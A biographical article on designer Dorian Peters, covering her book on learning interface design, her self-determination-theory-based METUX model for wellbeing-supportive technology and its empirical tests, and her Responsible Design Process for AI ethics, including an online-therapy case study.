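# Dorian Peters: from designing learning interfaces to research on responsible AI

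## Her career, and her first field of interfaces for learning

Dorian Peters is a designer and design researcher at the University of Cambridge. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how computers should be designed for them. Her work has covered technology for learning, health and psychological wellbeing, and since about 2019 the ethics of artificial intelligence. She wrote *Interface Design for Learning* (2014) and co-wrote *Positive Computing*, a book on technology and wellbeing, with the engineer Rafael Calvo.

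In 2026 she is University Assistant Professor in Ethical Design at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge research centre on the nature, ethics and impact of AI. The *People* page of CFI's parent institute, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, gives this title and also lists her as Director of Short Courses. Her profile for the university's online courses, Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr Dorian Peters*, gives the post as "Ethical Design and AI", almost certainly the same job, and adds the role of Associate Director (Education). She also directs the Cambridge Ethical Design Lab, a research group inside CFI, and is a senior research associate at the Intellectual Forum, part of Jesus College.

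### Career

Many short biographies of Peters are available, but they are often out of date. The one at The Conversation lists her lab at Cambridge in the heading and at Sydney in the text below. The order of events is clear even where dates are uncertain.

Peters took her first degree at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Cambridge Advance Online lists it as a Bachelor of Humanities and Arts. An older page, Sydney Business Insights' *Dorian Peters*, lists a bachelor's in writing and film directing, which may be the same degree described by its subjects. She has worked as a multimedia designer since 1998, according to her publisher's biography, Peachpit's *Dorian Peters*. In 2001 she moved from Los Angeles to Sydney, where she took a Master of Multimedia Design at the University of Sydney. The Conversation also gives 2001 for the master's, but doesn't specify whether she began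 or finished it that year.

Peters then came to specialise in design for learning. Peachpit credits her with award-winning learning programs for Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge, and with work for Westpac Bank, the broadcaster ABC and BMG Music. She helped to found the eLearning Network of Australasia. By about 2014, according to The Learning Guild's *Dorian Peters*, she was directing online strategy for Sydney's Faculty of Education and belonged to the university's Centre for Research on Computer Supported Learning and Cognition (CoCo). She worked at CoCo for at least eight years and coordinated the launch of its master's degree in learning science and technology. She also became "creative leader" of Calvo's Positive Computing Lab in the engineering faculty, and her work on wellbeing grew out of that role.

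Peters most likely moved to Britain in 2019, though the evidence doesn't establish the month. The best evidence is the affiliations on her papers. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) lists her address as Sydney in May 2018. *Responsible AI* (Peters, Vold and colleagues, 2020) lists her at CFI and the Dyson School of Design Engineering at Imperial College London. The journal received the second manuscript on 11 November 2019 and published it in February 2020, and authors sometimes update their affiliations between submission and publication. Calvo joined Imperial in July 2019, according to Imperial Tech Foresight's *Next 20 years* (2020), and Peters probably moved around the same time.

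At Cambridge she was first CFI's Associate Director and a Senior Research Fellow, and she kept a research post at Imperial. The University of Sydney later awarded her a doctorate, in 2022, for *Designing for psychological wellbeing*, a thesis on a toolkit for designers. By then she had been in practice for more than twenty years and had published two books. She probably started as an assistant professor at Cambridge in September 2025. The university's advertisement, *Assistant Professorship in AI and Ethical Design*, gave a closing date of 2 February 2025 and an expected start of 1 September 2025. In October 2025 the institute announced in *New faculty at ITH* that she had "recently joined" CFI, although she had previously been its associate director.

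### Collaborators and work at Cambridge

Peters has done almost all of her research with co-authors, who come from several disciplines. Her most regular co-author, Calvo, is a professor of engineering who won an Australian Research Council fellowship in 2015 to study the design of technology that supports wellbeing. He now leads a design engineering group at Imperial. Their shared website, Positive Computing, presents their work as a joint programme, and Peters leads the Cambridge side. Another co-author, the psychologist Richard Ryan, developed self-determination theory (SDT), an account of motivation and wellbeing, with Edward Deci. Most of Peters's writing since 2018 uses SDT as its psychological basis, including her work on METUX, the model that she, Calvo and Ryan built to apply the theory to technology.

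Naseem Ahmadpour and Lian Loke, both design researchers at Sydney, worked with Peters on the doctoral project, according to its University of Sydney page. The philosopher Karina Vold co-wrote the 2020 paper on building ethical analysis into product design with her. Her colleagues at the Ethical Design Lab include Tomasz Hollanek, who works on AI ethics and critical design, according to the Pulitzer Center's page *Tomasz Hollanek*, and Eleanor Drage, who applies feminist theory to AI ethics.

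Much of her work at Cambridge has been teaching and institution-building. According to *Dorian Peters*, an older staff profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, she organised the launch of a new degree at the centre, the Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society. In her present post, she shares the teaching, supervision and admissions for that degree and a related MPhil, and runs the centre's short courses. She founded HCI@Cam, the university's network for human-computer interaction. She is also an academic member of the AI Ambassadors Network of Britain's National Health Service, where her lab works with a group on AI and mental health.

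Accounts of her role in the journal *AI and Ethics* differ. Cambridge Advance Online lists her as "Founder and Editorial Board Member", while an earlier biography, *Dorian Peters*, says only that she was on the founding editorial board. She has certainly served on the board, but it is unclear whether she started the journal.

### *Interface Design for Learning*

An interface is the part of a product that a person sees, hears and operates. In an online course, it includes the text and pictures on the screen, the menus, and the button that pauses the video. User experience (UX) is broader and covers what a person perceives, feels and can do while using a product. The profession that designs for this is also called UX. UTS's *An acronym with an X in it always gets cool points* (2017) explains that a UX designer starts from who the users are and what they want to achieve, and fits the system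 to them.

In the early 2010s, Peters complained that UX designers were building more and more products for learners but knew very little about learning. She first said so in a short manifesto in 2011. In *Say Hello to Learning Interface Design*, she argued that choices about graphics, the order of tasks, animation and narration can determine how well people learn, and that colleagues still dismissed visual design as decoration. She wanted a new speciality with its own name because she thought a name would encourage research and help designers pool knowledge.

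New Riders, an imprint of Pearson, published the book in December 2013, with a copyright date of 2014. Peters defines her subject as the visual and multimedia design of a learning product, the organisation of its information, its usability and the way people interact with it on screen. She leaves decisions about what to teach, and through which activities, to instructional designers. Most of the advice is in six of the eleven chapters, which cover visual, social and emotional learning, multimedia and games, mobile devices, and the design of learning spaces. Each of the six presents research first and then strategies. On *Interface Design for Learning*, her web page for the book, Peters counts 104 strategies.

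Learners need a different kind of interface because learning requires them to change, and that takes effort. On a shopping site, the designer tries to let people finish a task with as little effort as possible. The designer of a learning interface has to remove the effort caused by a bad layout but keep the effort that comes from the subject. *Learner Centered Design (Book Review)*, by C. Kamishlian in User Experience Magazine, identifies the book's starting point as this need for an interface that challenges users but stays out of their way.

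Peters uses cognitive load theory to tell the two kinds of effort apart. People can hold only a few items in working memory at once. The classic estimate is seven, plus or minus two, but later researchers have put it nearer four. John Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist, applied this limit to learning. Extraneous load is anything that takes up working memory without helping the learner, such as hard-to-read text, and it leaves less room for the lesson. The American psychologist Richard Mayer added that people process what they see and what they hear through separate channels, each with its own limit, and that learners must select, organise and connect material before they understand it. He spent over 15 years testing combinations of text, pictures, video and sound against this theory, as Peters recounts in the chapter that UXmatters reprinted as *Interface Design for Learning*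 (2014).

One strategy that follows is to put words next to the picture they explain. Suppose a diagram of the heart has numbered parts and a key in the caption. The learner reads a label, holds it in mind, searches the diagram for the number and goes back for the next. This searching uses up memory the learner needs for the anatomy, and putting the labels on the diagram removes it. In her UXmatters article *UX for Learning* (2012), Peters extends the rule to quizzes, saying that feedback on a wrong answer should appear beside the answer and not at the foot of the screen. She also advises against showing text while a video plays, since both compete for the visual channel, while narration uses the auditory one.

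A second strategy, which is harder for designers to accept, is to leave out material that is interesting but irrelevant. Her example is a physics lesson on lightning with a sidebar about the person whom lightning has struck most often. She reports research showing that such additions hurt learning, as does background music. One reader of the article objected that music between segments kept him listening to an educational podcast. He may be right about himself without contradicting the research, because Mayer's principles concern how much people take in from a lesson that has their attention, and he was describing what kept his attention. Both matter in a course that people can abandon at any moment, but the article doesn't explain how to balance them.

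People learn a physical procedure, such as folding origami, better from video or animation, and a conceptual process, such as how rain forms, better from a series of still pictures. Peters explains that stills make learners work out for themselves, at their own pace, how one stage leads to the next, whereas an animation shows them the connection and sets the speed. She says physical skills are an exception because humans evolved to pick them up by watching, but this is a guess, which she introduces with "apparently". The first explanation is more useful to a designer because it implies that good pause and replay controls should remove some of an animation's disadvantage. Peters recommends such controls elsewhere in the article.

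She acknowledges the main limit on all this advice, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Guidelines that help novices no longer help people who already know the subject, and in a few cases make them learn less. A doctor studying advanced biology can learn as well from plain text as from text with pictures. The article also gives no effect sizes, so a designer who can follow only three of its fourteen guidelines cannot tell which three to pick.

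Peters's chapter on learning covers four theories. Behaviourism explains learning through reward and punishment, cognitivism treats the mind as a computer, constructivism holds that learners build knowledge out of their own experience, and connectivism values the ability to connect to new knowledge above what a person already knows. She says that the choice of theory can determine whether a course is a fixed sequence for one person or an open space for a group, but she declines to rank the theories and recommends using them in complementary ways. That is reasonable in a survey, but the theories do not always agree in practice. Peters writes favourably about open-ended, collaborative environments in the chapter, while the 2012 article reports that unguided exploration is not effective for specific learning outcomes and that novices are bad at choosing their own path. A designer has to settle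 such cases by asking what the learners already know and how the course defines success, an approach that the article's advice on learner control suggests.

Reviewers liked the book. In *Interface Design for Learning Review*, Quinn (2014), who had trained in an HCI research group and taught UX, called it the first book he had seen on interfaces for learning. He singled out the chapter on learning theory as well grounded. It is, but it contains slips he didn't mention, such as announcing five categories in Benjamin Bloom's classification of learning goals and then listing six. TD Magazine's *E-Learning Is No House of Cards* (2014) praised the clear, actionable advice. The Learning Guild's *Book Review* valued the caveats attached to some strategies. Its closest remark to a criticism was that many items on the closing checklist, which Peters had adapted from Jakob Nielsen's usability rules,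 may seem obvious.

These reviews are good evidence that practitioners found the book readable and useful. They all come from trade publications and professional blogs, and the Guild was not neutral, since it had hosted a webinar by Peters in February 2014. None of the reviewers asked whether products designed with her strategies teach better than others. The research behind the book mostly tests principles one at a time under controlled conditions, whereas a real course combines dozens of them.

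The speciality she called for has more or less arrived as learning experience design, a label Peters was already using in 2012. *Learning Experience Design*, a text from EdTech Books, discusses a 2020 volume whose editors found little agreement on terms and no guidelines for applying user-centred methods in the field. Tawfik, Schmidt and colleagues later asked 16 experts about the field in an eDelphi study, which seeks consensus through repeated rounds of questions. The panel agreed that the field centres on the learner and borrows the practices of human-centred design, which is close to what Peters had argued.

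By then Peters's own interests had moved towards motivation, which she discusses at the end of the 2012 article. She was sceptical of the fashion for adding points, badges and leaderboards to educational software, because these extrinsic rewards give people a reason to collect points but not to care about the subject. She reported that learning does not improve when players focus on the goals of the game instead of the goals of the lesson. She asked what children already enjoy about reading and writing, and suggested having them write a letter to Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, instead of just filling in a template. The difference between doing something for a reward and doing it for its own sake is also central to self-determination theory.

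## Design for wellbeing: changing the technology instead of the user

Large technology companies have responded to worries about the psychological effects of their products with "digital wellbeing" initiatives. Most of these encourage people to change how they use technology. Peters and her colleagues want designers to change the products instead. On their project page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, they say it is unclear why users should "bear the burden" of regulating themselves against designs that don't fit their psychological needs.

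The opposing view, that people should learn to manage their own use, has some merit. People want different things from the same app, and they can silence its notifications without waiting for a company to act. Peters herself recommends adjustable notifications in her design guidelines, where she also praises the "focus view" in Microsoft Word, which hides everything a writer doesn't need. The two sides disagree about who should do most to resolve conflicts between a product and its users' needs.

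### From *Positive Computing* to three needs

Peters and Calvo set out an early version of this approach in *Positive Computing* (MIT Press, 2014). They argued that designers of any technology, not just mental health apps, should consider wellbeing. A designer would choose a psychological factor that research has linked to wellbeing, such as self-awareness, compassion or gratitude. The designer would then draw on the research about that factor and check the design with psychologists' existing measures. Peters and Calvo also warned that social features in a mindfulness app may lead people to compare themselves with others, which defeats the purpose of mindfulness.

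Peters and Calvo soon criticized the approach themselves. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, a 2018 paper with Ryan, they said that nobody had yet identified clear design features tied to the determinants. They added that neither their book nor three other approaches to designing for wellbeing could help a designer tell healthy from addictive engagement.

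Their solution was to work with far fewer concepts, which they took from SDT. The theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy means acting willingly and by one's own values, competence means feeling effective, and relatedness means feeling connected to others. Autonomy in this sense is different from independence, because someone who gladly leaves a decision to an expert they trust is still acting autonomously.

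SDT counts something as a basic need only if satisfying it is rewarding in itself and helps people flourish, frustrating it harms them, and both hold across cultures and ages. The design researcher Marc Hassenzahl and his colleagues had counted popularity as a need, but Peters, Calvo and Ryan think it is an outcome that people sometimes want and that depends on relatedness and competence. They treat compassion, one of the determinants in the 2014 book, in much the same way. They chose the three needs mainly because so much evidence supports them, including a meta-analysis of 184 studies in health.

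They also claim that the needs are always safe targets for design, because people can't "overfill" on them. People can have too much stimulation, but nobody wishes they were less competent, and someone tired of company has had too much contact, not too much connection. This is plausible as a claim about feelings but less reassuring as advice to designers, who control only one product in a person's life. The same paper describes games that satisfy needs so well during play that other parts of life suffer. A designer can therefore overdo need satisfaction in one product, even if nobody can have too much of it overall.

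### How METUX works

In the METUX model, a product's features satisfy or frustrate the three needs, and this affects the user's motivation, engagement and wellbeing. Long-term wellbeing is hard to observe during a design project, so designers can measure how well the product meets these needs and adjust features until the scores improve. For a wearable device, they would check whether its feedback makes people feel more capable or just gives them empty praise and meaningless numbers.

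In their model, Peters, Calvo and Ryan also distinguish six spheres of experience in which these effects occur. "Supporting autonomy", for example, could mean letting people customise a program or building a self-driving car that gives someone with impaired vision more freedom in daily life.

| Sphere | With a fitness tracker | What the designer needs to find out | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Buying the device | Does the person want it, and expect to be able to use it? | Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption (ACTA) |
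| Interface | Controls, navigation, display and appearance | Does using the device feel easy, with useful options? | Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction (TENS), interface version |
| Task | Counting steps, monitoring heart rate, timing sessions | Is tracking satisfying or frustrating? | TENS, task version |
| Behaviour | Exercising | Does the wearer feel more willing and able to exercise? | An existing questionnaire on exercise |
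| Life | Overall wellbeing | Does the device help or harm the rest of the wearer's life? | TENS, life version |
| Society | The health of the population | What happens to everyone, including people without a tracker? | Population measures of flourishing |

A fitness tracker can succeed in one sphere and fail in another. Someone may like the display and enjoy counting steps without feeling more willing to exercise. An employee whose boss insists on the device starts with little autonomy, however good the controls are. The authors expect society to be the hardest sphere to assess. Peters later used the spheres for ethical analysis as well.

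The authors also use the spheres to describe addiction. A casual game with plenty of choices, quick feedback and challenges at the right level satisfies autonomy and competence at the interface. But if the player can't stop, the game crowds out other activities. Relatedness falls as the player neglects friends and family, and autonomy falls because they no longer spend their time in line with their values. A company that measures only the experience of playing will think the game is a success, so the authors say that anyone who claims a product is harmless must measure its effects on life as a whole.

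The full set has five questionnaires, one for each sphere except society. The adoption questionnaire has 12 items on why a person uses the technology and two on whether they feel competent to use it, according to *Identifying Factors of User Acceptance of a Drone-Based Medication Delivery*, which used it. The interface and task questionnaires are adapted from one for video games. The life questionnaire includes statements such as "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". The 2018 paper recommended existing questionnaires or adaptations of them for behaviour, and a later revision added a dedicated one.

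### Testing the model

Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes (2021), in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, surveyed 426 students, about half in Norway and half recruited through an online service. Each student named a digital tool they used for learning, then rated how well its interface, and the task of learning with it, satisfied their needs for autonomy and competence. The researchers used a structural equation model to jointly estimate the statistical relationships from the interface to the task, and from the task to engagement, perceived learning and wellbeing.

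The results supported the first link. Students who felt competent with the interface also tended to feel competent at the task, and the two measures shared about 66% of their variance. The researchers concluded that the spheres are distinct, but the overlap is large. The later links were weaker. Students who felt more competent at the task reported somewhat higher wellbeing but were less absorbed in the tool. Neither need predicted how much students thought they had learned once the model included both.

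Three of the questionnaires also fitted the data poorly at first, and the researchers had to drop two items and adjust the statistical model. They left out relatedness because they couldn't tell which of the students' many tools had social features.

In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*, Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) revised the questionnaires to measure need satisfaction and frustration separately, because earlier research had found that they have different effects. After testing long versions on 353 people, they surveyed 1,221 users of Facebook, TikTok and the learning platforms Blackboard and Moodle, and cut each subscale to three items. The short versions mostly fitted the data well, though the interface scale had the weakest fit.

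In all four spheres measured, people gave higher star ratings to products that better satisfied their needs, with correlations ranging from 0.24 to 0.45. Competence at the interface correlated much more strongly (0.76) with a standard usability score. This confirms that the interface scale measures something relevant, but also suggests that a company that already tests usability will learn less from it than from the other scales.

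The researchers also looked for the pattern in the game example by counting people who scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life. This group made up 9% of TikTok users, 5% of Facebook users, 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users. These figures are weak evidence of addiction, because the share was as high for Blackboard as for Facebook, and students are unlikely to use Blackboard compulsively. Some may simply resent software that their university makes them use. The TikTok figure also represents fewer than 30 people, and the analysis was exploratory.

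When the researchers used all the spheres together to predict satisfaction with each product, only satisfaction at the interface predicted satisfaction with Blackboard and Moodle. For Facebook and TikTok, the behaviour of keeping up with friends and family mattered more. Oddly, people who were more frustrated in that behaviour were also more satisfied with the app in this analysis. The researchers suggest that overlap between the scales caused this, and they are probably right, since the simple correlations link more frustration to less satisfaction. The same overlap makes it risky to rank the spheres by importance.

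How often people used a product had little to do with whether it satisfied their needs in life. This fits poorly with the 2018 METUX paper's prediction that people would engage with technology to the extent that it satisfied their needs. Burnell and colleagues conclude that other factors probably drive frequency of use.

Participants in both studies answered questions only once, about products they already used. Their answers can show whether the questionnaires are consistent and whether people distinguish an app's controls from its place in their lives, but not whether satisfying needs makes people like a product. Someone who already likes TikTok may rate everything about it highly. The samples also exclude people who had given up on a product in frustration. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they didn't measure effects on wellbeing directly.

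Part of the model has experimental support. In 2012, Wei Peng and colleagues tested an exercise game with features they could turn on and off. One group of features supported autonomy, for example by letting players customise an avatar, and another supported competence by adapting the difficulty to the player. People enjoyed the game more with the features on, and changes in need satisfaction accounted for the difference. This supports the link from design to needs to enjoyment, but it doesn't establish an effect on players' lives outside the game.

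Qualitative research somewhat supports separating the spheres. In *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, a study of digital health technology in chronic care, patients struggled with their monitoring equipment and doubted the quality of its results. All the themes at the interface concerned frustration. Yet patients also became more aware of their health, and satisfying experiences stood out in the behaviour and life spheres, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the compulsive game.

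More recent work has extended these ideas but has not tested whether METUX improves products. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* (2026) reviews a broad literature on how digital technology both satisfies and frustrates autonomy. *Relationship-Centered Care* (2026) proposes using the six spheres to guide the design of AI for mental health care.

### Critics of SDT in HCI

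Some researchers think that HCI has accepted SDT too readily. Tyack and Mekler (2024), in *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research*, reviewed 259 papers and found that most made only perfunctory use of the theory. Researchers were generally unwilling to challenge it, even when their results did not fit it. Tyack and Mekler attribute part of the problem to SDT scholars, whose work on games they consider inconsistent and underspecified.

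Their review covers games, but it is relevant to METUX because Ryan co-authored the model and two of its questionnaires come from his work on games. There is some of the same reluctance in the tests of METUX. When the needs failed to predict learning, Jeno and colleagues looked for explanations in the tools and questionnaires rather than the theory.

In *Self-Determination Theory — I Choose You!*, Poeller and Phillips object to relying on a single theory of motivation. They compare SDT to Pikachu, the main character's favourite Pokémon, which is powerful and reliable but has weaknesses. Hassenzahl's disagreement with Peters and her co-authors over popularity is a small example of the risk. A designer who measures only SDT's three needs will miss anything that doesn't reduce to them.

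Other findings fit METUX better. In *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, Bennett and Mekler (2024) analysed 497 experiences with technology and found five patterns of motivation, which differed in need satisfaction, emotion and usability. METUX allows for such differences, as the 2018 paper distinguishes people who use a product because they value its purpose from people who are pressured into using it, even if neither group finds it fun.

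Peters has worked with several of these critics. In 2022 she, Tyack, Mekler and five others organised a workshop on SDT at CHI, a major HCI conference. The workshop's web page, Positive Computing's *Self-Determination Theory in HCI*, describes the use of the theory in the field as often "superficial and disjointed". In 2026 six of the organisers, including Peters and Mekler, published a paper on the workshop's outcomes.

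### From the model to design guidelines

Gabriela Villalobos-Zúñiga, who also helped to organise the workshop, had raised a more practical objection in 2020, when she was looking for ways to design apps that support the three needs. In the University of Lausanne's *A review of Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, she complained that METUX divides existing products into spheres but doesn't explain how to build an interface or a task that satisfies needs. She also wanted more help interpreting the questionnaire scores.

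She was right on both points. Peters later acknowledged that METUX doesn't identify specific guidelines or strategies. The 2023 study only partly solves the problem with the scores. It gives designers results from four well-known products for comparison, but doesn't establish what score is good enough.

Peters addressed the first problem in her doctorate. In *Tools for Wellbeing-Supportive Design*, Peters, Ahmadpour and Calvo (2020) conducted 15 interviews to find out what designers need in order to apply wellbeing research. The whole thesis involved 155 participants, through interviews and repeated rounds of work on a toolkit. Peters also investigated whether an online workshop that teams run themselves could work as well as the original in-person version.

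Positive Computing's free *Wellbeing Supportive Design Toolkit* includes a two-hour online workshop that needs no facilitator and a deck of 30 cards in four suits, covering psychological needs, spheres of experience, diagnosis and strategies. It also has checklists, prompts for generating ideas and the METUX questionnaires. According to the thesis, the toolkit was effective at turning psychology into practical guidance, as judged by designers' satisfaction and what they learned. These are reasonable measures of a teaching tool, but they don't show whether the designers went on to make products that were better for anyone's wellbeing.

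The toolkit's checklist is based on Peters's guidelines. *Wellbeing supportive design* (August 2021) lists 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, with 28 strategies for applying them. The published version, *Wellbeing Supportive Design Guidelines* (2022), has 15 heuristics and 30 strategies. Peters took most of the advice in the 2021 version from Ryan and Deci's 2017 book on SDT, and added material from technology research and existing guidelines for coaching, behaviour change and crisis communication. She kept only advice that designers could apply with little adaptation, so she left out "Show unconditional regard", which is useful to a health coach.

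One design heuristic is to communicate with users in ways that support their autonomy instead of controlling them. Peters illustrates it with EQ Clinic, a tool that helps medical students practise interviewing patients remotely. The system might show a student that they talked for 70% of the time. It leaves the student and teacher to decide whether that was too much, because the right amount depends on the conversation and they can judge this better than the software. Students also learn by interpreting the figure themselves.

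Another heuristic concerns rewards and builds on her earlier scepticism about points and badges. A meta-analysis of 128 studies found that rewards for engaging in, completing or performing well at a task undermined intrinsic motivation, whereas positive feedback strengthened it. Peters therefore advises designers to use rewards as information about effort and progress. She also advises them to reward the behaviour that matters rather than a proxy for it. If a fitness tracker rewards only the step count, for instance, people may find ways to raise the count without getting more exercise.

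This advice is harder to apply than it looks. Peters approves of a badge for reaching 100k as feedback on progress, but the badge still depends on performance, so it could please one person and put pressure on another. The designer would have to test how people experience it, and the guidelines list signs of frustration to listen for. For example, if users describe a product as nagging, manipulative or judgmental, it is probably frustrating their autonomy.

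Some needs still conflict. Asking for informed consent respects autonomy but adds an inconvenient step, and Peters says there are "no easy answers" to such trade-offs. She recommends that teams with diverse stakeholders negotiate them, and that designers explain the reason for any inconvenience.

She also acknowledges that her guidelines rest on weaker evidence than Jakob Nielsen's usability heuristics, which came mainly from hundreds of user tests and which designers have since applied for decades. Her guidelines adapt findings from other fields, and she expects testing to change them. Two outside researchers reviewed the list and agreed with it. They were probably her regular collaborators Ahmadpour and Ryan, whom the acknowledgements thank for feedback.

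A larger obstacle is that designers don't always decide what a product is for. Peters notes that two of her heuristics, on empathising with users and supporting mindful attention, may not suit every business model. Burnell and colleagues argue that companies would benefit from meeting users' needs, because satisfied users are more willing to recommend a product. But they found little connection between how well a product met users' needs and how often people used it, so a company that earns money from people's attention may have little commercial reason to follow the advice.

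## Responsible AI as part of the design process

In December 2017, while Peters and Calvo were still in Sydney, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest professional body for technology, released draft guidelines called *Ethically Aligned Design*. About 250 people, including Peters and Calvo, had worked on them. *Report Offers Guidelines for Ethics of Technology Design* (Calvo and Peters, 2017) explained the five general principles to the public. Under these principles, technology should protect human rights, and its makers should use established measures of wellbeing, accept accountability, make their processes transparent and reduce the risk of misuse.

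The guidelines were less definite about particular cases. Calvo and Peters asked what happens to children who spend hours a day talking to Siri or Alexa. The IEEE admitted how little anyone knew, and recommended that parents, social workers and governments learn to spot harm and, if necessary, shut the technology down. Calvo and Peters pointed out that this is difficult, as it is for parents who try to forbid YouTube.

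By early 2020 there were more than 70 published sets of ethical principles for AI. That year Peters wrote *Responsible AI* with Vold, Calvo and Diana Robinson, a doctoral student in computer science. They argued that no principle can both apply everywhere and be specific enough to settle a case. Fairness may mean giving a disadvantaged group extra support in one context but not in another. Equally important principles can also conflict, as when a team can make a system more accurate only by collecting more private data.

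They concluded that a team needs a rigorous process for making such decisions. The team should involve the people affected and experts from several disciplines, and record the values and reasons behind each decision so that outsiders can examine the reasoning if something goes wrong. The team can still use principles as headings under which to look for problems.

### The Responsible Design Process

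Peters and her co-authors started from the "double diamond", the UK Design Council's popular diagram of how designers alternate between exploring possibilities and narrowing them down. They added work on wellbeing and ethics to each phase, and added another phase after launch.

In the research phase, designers already interview and observe the people who will use a product. Peters and her co-authors suggest adjusting these methods so that participants also reflect on ethical and psychological questions, and adding an expert review. In the insights phase, the team also analyses what it has learned using a theory of wellbeing and then an ethical framework, to find likely harms, biases and tensions. The team brings these to the ideation phase, so that people can propose ways to resolve tensions before the design is settled.

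Once there are prototypes, the team and a wide range of stakeholders speculate together about the good and bad effects of each one. The last phase is evaluation in use. People use products in ways nobody planned, so after release the team has to measure the effects on users and look for effects on their families, society and the planet.

Wellbeing is a separate part of the process because psychologists have already developed ways to measure it and design for it. Psychology can't settle most questions about fairness or the control of data. A wellbeing score also can't determine whose wellbeing should come first when a product helps some people at the expense of others.

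This division is practical, but autonomy falls on both sides of it, as a basic psychological need and as a standard principle of AI ethics. People might report in a questionnaire that they feel free when they use an app, even though the company is using their data in ways they would reject if they knew. A team that treats autonomy only as a matter of wellbeing could miss this.

The paper also extends the six spheres of METUX to any ethical value. At adoption, a company can force an upgrade on its users or invite them to try it first. At the level of tasks, a food diary might contribute to an eating disorder. In society, a self-driving car that gives a passenger with impaired vision more freedom could also put a driver out of work. The paper's examples of measurement, however, cover only autonomy and wellbeing. For effects on society, it recommends "consequence scanning", a structured group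 exercise from the nonprofit Doteveryone.

In 2014, Calvo, Peters and two colleagues proposed four "spheres of autonomy", which METUX later expanded. In a companion chapter, *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020), Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan applied the expanded version to AI.

### A case study in online therapy

A health technology company commissioned the team to study a service in which patients with depression or anxiety exchange text messages with a human therapist. The service used data to assist therapists, not to replace them. The case study doesn't name the company, but the paper thanks IESO Health for its support, and Peters's older CFI profile lists IESO Digital Health among the organisations she has worked for.

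The team reviewed the literature and organised its findings under five principles. Four come from medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, was added for AI and covers whether people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Support users' autonomy; be open about the use of mental health data and store it securely |
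| Beneficence (doing good) | Weigh benefits and risks for everyone involved; study the needs of diverse groups; support authentic human contact |
| Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | Prevent people from losing skills by relying on technology; protect privacy because of the stigma of mental illness |
| Justice | Acknowledge, and possibly pay for, the human work behind algorithms; make the service accessible |
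| Explicability | Be transparent and accountable in every use of the technology |

The first recommendation shows how the team turned a principle into a design. In medical ethics, respecting autonomy means protecting patients' right to make their own decisions or leave them to someone else. Mental illness complicates this because it can impair judgement. The team therefore accepts that a therapist may sometimes have to put safety first, and that a service may need to help patients build their autonomy over time.

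The team took practical advice from SDT, which describes how one person can support another's autonomy, including by seeking their ideas, giving reasons for requests and offering meaningful choices. Designers can't work out alone which choices are meaningful to someone with depression, so they should involve people who have had it. The team also expects clients to want control over when the service shares their data and with whom. A developer could build that setting, but it is harder to decide what the service should do when a client at risk of suicide has chosen not to share something with the therapist. The analysis gives no rule for when safety should override that choice.

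The recommendation on skills is less complete. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a therapist identifies a patient's problem, breaks it into parts and suggests ways to change how the patient thinks and acts. Software could assist with every step, but a therapist who relied on it might become worse at face-to-face sessions. Patients might stop reflecting on their own moods and not know what to do when their phone's battery runs out. The team suggests having backup procedures for when the technology fails and keeping it out of some areas that need human judgement. Developers would choose those areas with therapists and patients, then check the results after release.

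This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence is indirect. The paper cites research on the loss of memory and navigation skills, and mentions Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. None of the research measures therapists who have used such software. The advice also doesn't specify which parts of therapy to automate, which is what a developer would most need to know.

Other recommendations concerned people whom a product team might forget. Employees who label therapy conversations to train an algorithm may find them distressing, so they need training and support. An app's name matters too, because some people avoid apps with "mood" or "mental health" in the title in case others see it on their phones.

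### What the case can support

Peters and her co-authors concede that another team would reach different results, although they expect some overlap. They also say the process reduces risk but doesn't guarantee a harmless product. Differences are tolerable if each team records its reasons, because a reader can then see where the teams' reasoning diverged. It would be more worrying if one team missed a serious harm that another found easily. Nobody has given the same product to several teams to find out how often that happens.

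The case covers one activity, an expert review, in the first of the five phases. The company later combined the review with its own user research to develop ideas. There is no report of which recommendations it adopted or whether patients benefited. An ordinary review of medical ethics might have produced much the same recommendations, and there was no comparison to rule this out.

The review also falls short of its authors' own standards. They insist that designers work directly with patients, but they based this analysis on the literature and their own experience. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team had expertise in psychology, listing it among the team's disciplines in one passage and among those an ideal project would add in another.

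A more general weakness is that nothing obliges a company to publish its record or act on it. The authors hope that the process will give professionals "the reassurance of having acted responsibly". That reassurance could be a drawback if managers have already decided to launch and the team's analysis only makes everyone feel better about the decision.

### Criticism of ethics toolkits

The same problem affects many of the tools researchers and companies have produced to put AI ethics into practice. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) analysed 27 of them. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they also called for wider participation. They did not deal with the organisational, labour and political side of ethics work, such as whether an employee who finds a problem has the power to act on it.

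The 2020 framework avoids part of this criticism. Peters and her co-authors say that no discipline can do ethical analysis alone, and their therapy recommendations cover underpaid data work and business models that conflict with patients' interests. But none of the five phases includes a decision on whether to build the product, and the framework doesn't specify who could stop its development.

Peters, Calvo and the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave also made a broader call for impact assessment in *Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, published in February 2020. Peters and colleagues cite it when they compare ethical assessment to the environmental assessments done in other kinds of engineering. Many countries legally require an environmental assessment before a developer can build a dam or a motorway, whereas the Responsible Design Process is voluntary.

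### The toolkit for the EU AI Act

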